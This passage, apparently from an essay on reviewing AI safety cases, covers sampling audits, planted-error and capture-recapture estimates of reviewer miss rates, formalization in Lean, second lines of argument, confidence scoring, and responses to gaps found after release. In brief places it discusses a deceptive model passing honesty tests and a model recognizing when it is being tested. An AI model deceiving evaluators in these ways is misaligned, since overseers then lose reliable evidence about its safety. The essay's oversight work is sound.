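Even a good ranking leaves many steps that nobody has time to check. A random sample can show how common flaws are among them. If 1% of the steps are flawed, the chance that n randomly chosen steps are all sound is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So a reviewer who checks about 300 random steps and finds no flaw can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are flawed. To make the same claim with a plan that allows one flaw in the sample, the reviewer would need to check 473 steps.

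Somebody other than the author should draw the sample, preferably using a method anyone can repeat, as Bernstein does for his cryptography papers. Checking 300 steps at half an hour each takes 150 hours, at least 15 times as long as referees say they spend on an average mathematics paper.

A 100-step argument needs a flaw rate of 0.01% per step to have a 99% chance of being sound, so a rate just under 1% is also far too high. Showing that the rate is as low as 0.01% would take an audit of about 30,000 steps that found no flaws. Audits are therefore better suited to the large body of material that supports a safety case, such as test transcripts or alerts that monitors have dismissed. Reviewers can check all eight steps of the inability argument instead.

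We also need to know what fraction of flaws the auditors catch. If they notice only 60% of the flaws in the steps they check, the sample must grow from about 300 steps to about 500 to support the same claim.

### Testing the reviewers

To estimate how many flaws reviewers miss, someone can insert known flaws into a copy of the safety case and count how many the reviewers find. Suppose they find 12 of 20 planted flaws, along with 9 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers also found about 60% of the real ones, so the case had about 15 and they missed about 6.

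That estimate is rough, because 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from 36% to 81%, so the total could be from 11 to 25. Writing plausible errors also takes skill, and nobody can plant a kind of error they haven't thought of. The people who plant the errors should therefore include some from outside the company. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend outside reviewers because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

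Another method needs no planted errors, only two reviewers who work separately. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations, and according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers adopted it in 1992. The formula, given in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models*, is

estimated total = (flaws found by the first reviewer × flaws found by the second) ÷ flaws found by both.

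Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the flaws that the first one found, so they probably find about half of all flaws. Since they found 15, the total is about 30. Together the two reviewers found 25 different flaws, so they missed about 5. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, describe using such an estimate to decide whether a document needs another inspection.

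The formula assumes that the reviewers find flaws independently, which *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) questions. Suppose the document contains another 20 flaws, all in steps that both reviewers skip because they look standard. The three counts stay the same, so the estimate is still 30, but the true total is 50, and 25 flaws remain instead of 5. Less extreme cases have the same bias. When both reviewers find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, their lists overlap a lot, which makes the estimate too low.

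The estimate can also be too high. Greenwell and colleagues found 29 fallacies in the safety case for flying aircraft closer together, but the formula gives about 68. One reader had stopped flagging a repeated mistake, which made the overlap smaller than it should have been. For the European airspace case, the formula gives 20 fallacies, compared with 14 found. Reviewers with different specialties also have little overlap in what they find, so a high estimate may only mean that the developer chose its reviewers well.

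For the same reason, two runs of one AI model are a poor substitute for two reviewers. Kong and colleagues' proof checker mostly missed the same errors on each run, so the formula would suggest that few errors remained even if both runs had missed many.

### Formalizing the deductions

Reviewers can leave the purely logical steps to a proof assistant such as Lean and spend their own time checking whether each statement means what it should. The deductions in the inability argument are simple enough that Lean would probably find no errors, so the benefit of formalizing the argument comes from having to define its terms.

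For example, whether M "can" solve a task depends on its tools and on how many attempts it gets. Once the definition includes both, the tests support only a claim about the testers' tools and number of attempts. Step 7 is supposed to extend this claim to the released model. The step is that the released version, with its users' tools, can do nothing relevant that the tested version couldn't. It doesn't mention attempts, so the argument doesn't cover an attacker who can try 10,000 times. Lean would not accept the final step until somebody added the missing premise, and the reviewers could then ask whether it is true.

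To check the definitions, someone who hasn't seen the original wording can translate the formal statements back into ordinary language. Differences between the translation and the original may reveal a misformalization. Reviewers should also read the list of unproved assumptions. Lamport's machine-checked version of the proof from Spivak assumes five simple facts about real numbers because the program he used could not yet prove them. Assuming these facts is harmless, but assuming that M never recognizes a test would not be.

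In 2011 Lamport expected it to take decades before writing a machine-checked proof was as easy as writing a careful informal one. AI has reduced the work much sooner than he expected. Boldt now thinks mathematicians who report AI-made proofs should have to supply formal versions. Castillo-Ramirez thinks most papers don't need a formal certificate, because he can check a specific objection in minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. A safety case has few deductions, so formalizing them should take little work, but people still have to review the evidence.

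### Adding a second line of argument

Some flaws will survive every check, so it helps if the conclusion doesn't depend on one argument. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) calculated how much a second argument helps. They considered the claim that a software-based safety system fails less than once in 1,000 times it is needed. One argument relies on thousands of tests without a failure, and the other on a mathematical verification that the software meets its specification.

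The two arguments use different evidence, but a mistake in the specification can undermine both. The specification defines what the software should do, and it also influences the *oracle*, the procedure for determining whether the software passed each test.

In one of their examples, each argument alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim. If the doubts were independent, both arguments together would leave a 1.4% doubt. Under more realistic assumptions, they leave 4.5%. The second argument therefore removes almost two-thirds of the doubt, but the remaining doubt is about three times what it would be if the doubts were independent. In most of their examples, the second argument helps less when doubts about the specification and the oracle tend to go together.

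A second argument can even lower confidence. In another example, an expert begins with 80% confidence in the claim, and 10,006 tests without a failure raise this to 99.96%. The software then passes verification, and confidence drops to 96.7%. The expert thinks that software built to a correct specification has less than a 1% chance of being perfect and passing, but that it always passes if the specification is wrong. Passing is therefore strong evidence that the specification is wrong, and the expert's doubt about the specification rises from 0.04% to 3.7%.

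Littlewood and Wright suspect that few real experts hold such extreme beliefs, but the same mechanism could well affect AI tests. If a deceptive model is at least as likely as an honest model to pass an honesty test, passing is no evidence of honesty.

Before paying for a second argument, a developer should list what each argument assumes and check for shared assumptions. The second argument may cost as much as the first, and the money might be better spent on a larger test.

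### Should confidence have a number?

After these checks, someone still has to decide whether the case is strong enough. Bloomfield and Rushby developed a method called Assurance 2.0 for building and judging safety cases. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), treats the argument as an approximation to a deductively valid proof. It ties confidence in the argument to the number and severity of the defeaters that people have considered and dealt with.

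Reviewers must resolve every known defeater, unless they can show that the remaining doubt poses a negligible risk. They must also watch for small doubts that add up. Ten minor warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable, but a hundred would not. The final standard is that no credible new information would change the verdict.

This is a demanding standard for known defeaters, but a careless review may find none because nobody looked. OCB2 had no known defeater for 14 years. The rule therefore works much better when combined with planted errors or other evidence that the reviewers can find flaws.

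Barrett and colleagues tried assigning probabilities to an inability argument about cyberattacks. For a fragment with seven components, 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubt that anyone could honestly claim that much confidence in judgments about future events, and reaching 95% for a whole safety case would be harder still. They note that their figures assume the components are independent and must all hold, and that separate arguments for the same claim might require less confidence in each component.

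Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed the two rules that Barrett and colleagues used, which multiply the confidences or add up the doubts. They no longer recommend either for general use, because calculated confidence keeps falling as an argument grows, almost regardless of its structure. Their new method chooses the rule according to how the claims work together. They show what different rules give for three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

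| How the three claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All must hold, and their doubts simply add up | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each covers an equal part of the danger | 85% |
| They address the same concerns, so only the strongest counts | 90% |
| Each is a separate argument for the whole conclusion, with independent doubts | 99.7% |

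A reviewer who misjudges how the claims fit together could report 99.7% confidence when the right figure is 61%. An error of a few percentage points in the confidence assigned to one claim would matter much less.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), Graydon and Holloway tested twelve earlier techniques and found examples with implausible results for nine. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and one had an example unsuitable for the test. In one technique, cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89% to 86%. In another, strong evidence about 20 hazards hid very poor evidence about one. Merging 19 of the well-supported hazards into one then changed the verdict from acceptable to unacceptable,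 although the system and the evidence were the same.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results because reviewers check the logic first and would reject a case with an untrustworthy hazard list before calculating anything. This works when reviewers can see that a claim is weak. But a flawed routine step looks sound, so reviewers would assign it high confidence, and that error would carry through the calculation.

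Their rule for combining separate arguments can also give less confidence than one of the arguments gives alone. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence, a separate analysis gives 90%, and there is a 90% chance that the two are independent enough. The rule gives a combined figure of 89.5%. But we still have the testing even if the arguments are not independent, so the combined figure should normally be at least 95%.

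Numbers can still be useful because verbal estimates are ambiguous. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that decision-makers understood "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Anthropic's "somewhat likely" could also be read in different ways. *Certus* (2025) offers a compromise. It treats confidence as a fuzzy set, which has no sharp boundary, and automatically checks that the rules for combining confidence handle defeaters properly.

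Graydon and Holloway think that whoever proposes a technique has to show that it works, for example with evidence that different analysts get similar results or that high scores go with fewer accidents. Until someone does, developers can reasonably use the numbers to find the claims that affect a decision most, but they shouldn't release a model because its total passed 95%.

### When someone finds a gap after release

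Reviewers will miss some gaps, so a safety case should say in advance what happens if someone finds one after the model is in use. The developer should first work out what remains of the case without the faulty step. If a separate argument still supports the top claim, the developer can usually keep the model running while it repairs the gap. If the faulty step was the main reason to believe the model was safe, the developer has to choose between pausing the model's use and adding safeguards.

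Suppose, with invented figures, that a week's pause would cost $10 million and that, if the safety claim is false, another week of normal use would do $1 billion of harm on average. A pause is then better than normal use if the claim has more than a 1% chance of being false. If cheap safeguards would prevent 90% of the harm, the developer should add them at once. A pause is then better than continued use with the safeguards only if the claim has more than a 10% chance of being false.

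A reasonable guess for mathematics is that a few percent of minor-looking gaps are fatal to the result, compared with about 40% of serious errors. If safety cases were similar, this developer should continue under safeguards after a minor-looking gap and pause after a serious one. The true shares for safety cases may well be higher. The risk of irreversible harm, such as deaths, is also a reason to pause sooner.

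The safeguards must not depend on the step that failed. If testers underestimated M's ability, monitoring designed for a weaker model may fail too. For example, a single misjudgment by OpenAI weakened both isolation and monitoring.

The developer should bear the burden of proof, because it had to show that the model was safe before releasing it, and a serious gap means that it has not yet done so. To prevent critics from halting any product just by claiming that its safety case has a gap, they should have to name the step and give a specific reason to doubt it, which others can often check quickly. The developer should then have a fixed deadline to repair the argument or restrict the model. Months of use without an accident are no substitute for the repair, as the Nimrod's record showed.

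A promise to pause also needs evidence. Barrett and colleagues considered a plan to withdraw a dangerous AI system within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. Monitors would detect the attack within a day, and the developer would update the safety case within five days and take the system offline within one more. Bloomfield and Rushby report the confidence in these steps as 48%, 81% and 56%. All three have to work, so confidence in the whole plan is only about 22%. A developer can rehearse such a plan before release and measure how long each step takes. If it publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, it can't withdraw the model, so reviewers should demand stronger evidence beforehand.

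Finally, other developers may have used the same faulty step. Castillo-Ramirez would like every mathematics paper to have a public record of reported mistakes, showing whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. A similar record for safety cases would let reviewers check whether a step has failed elsewhere, though developers would have to leave out details that could help an attacker.
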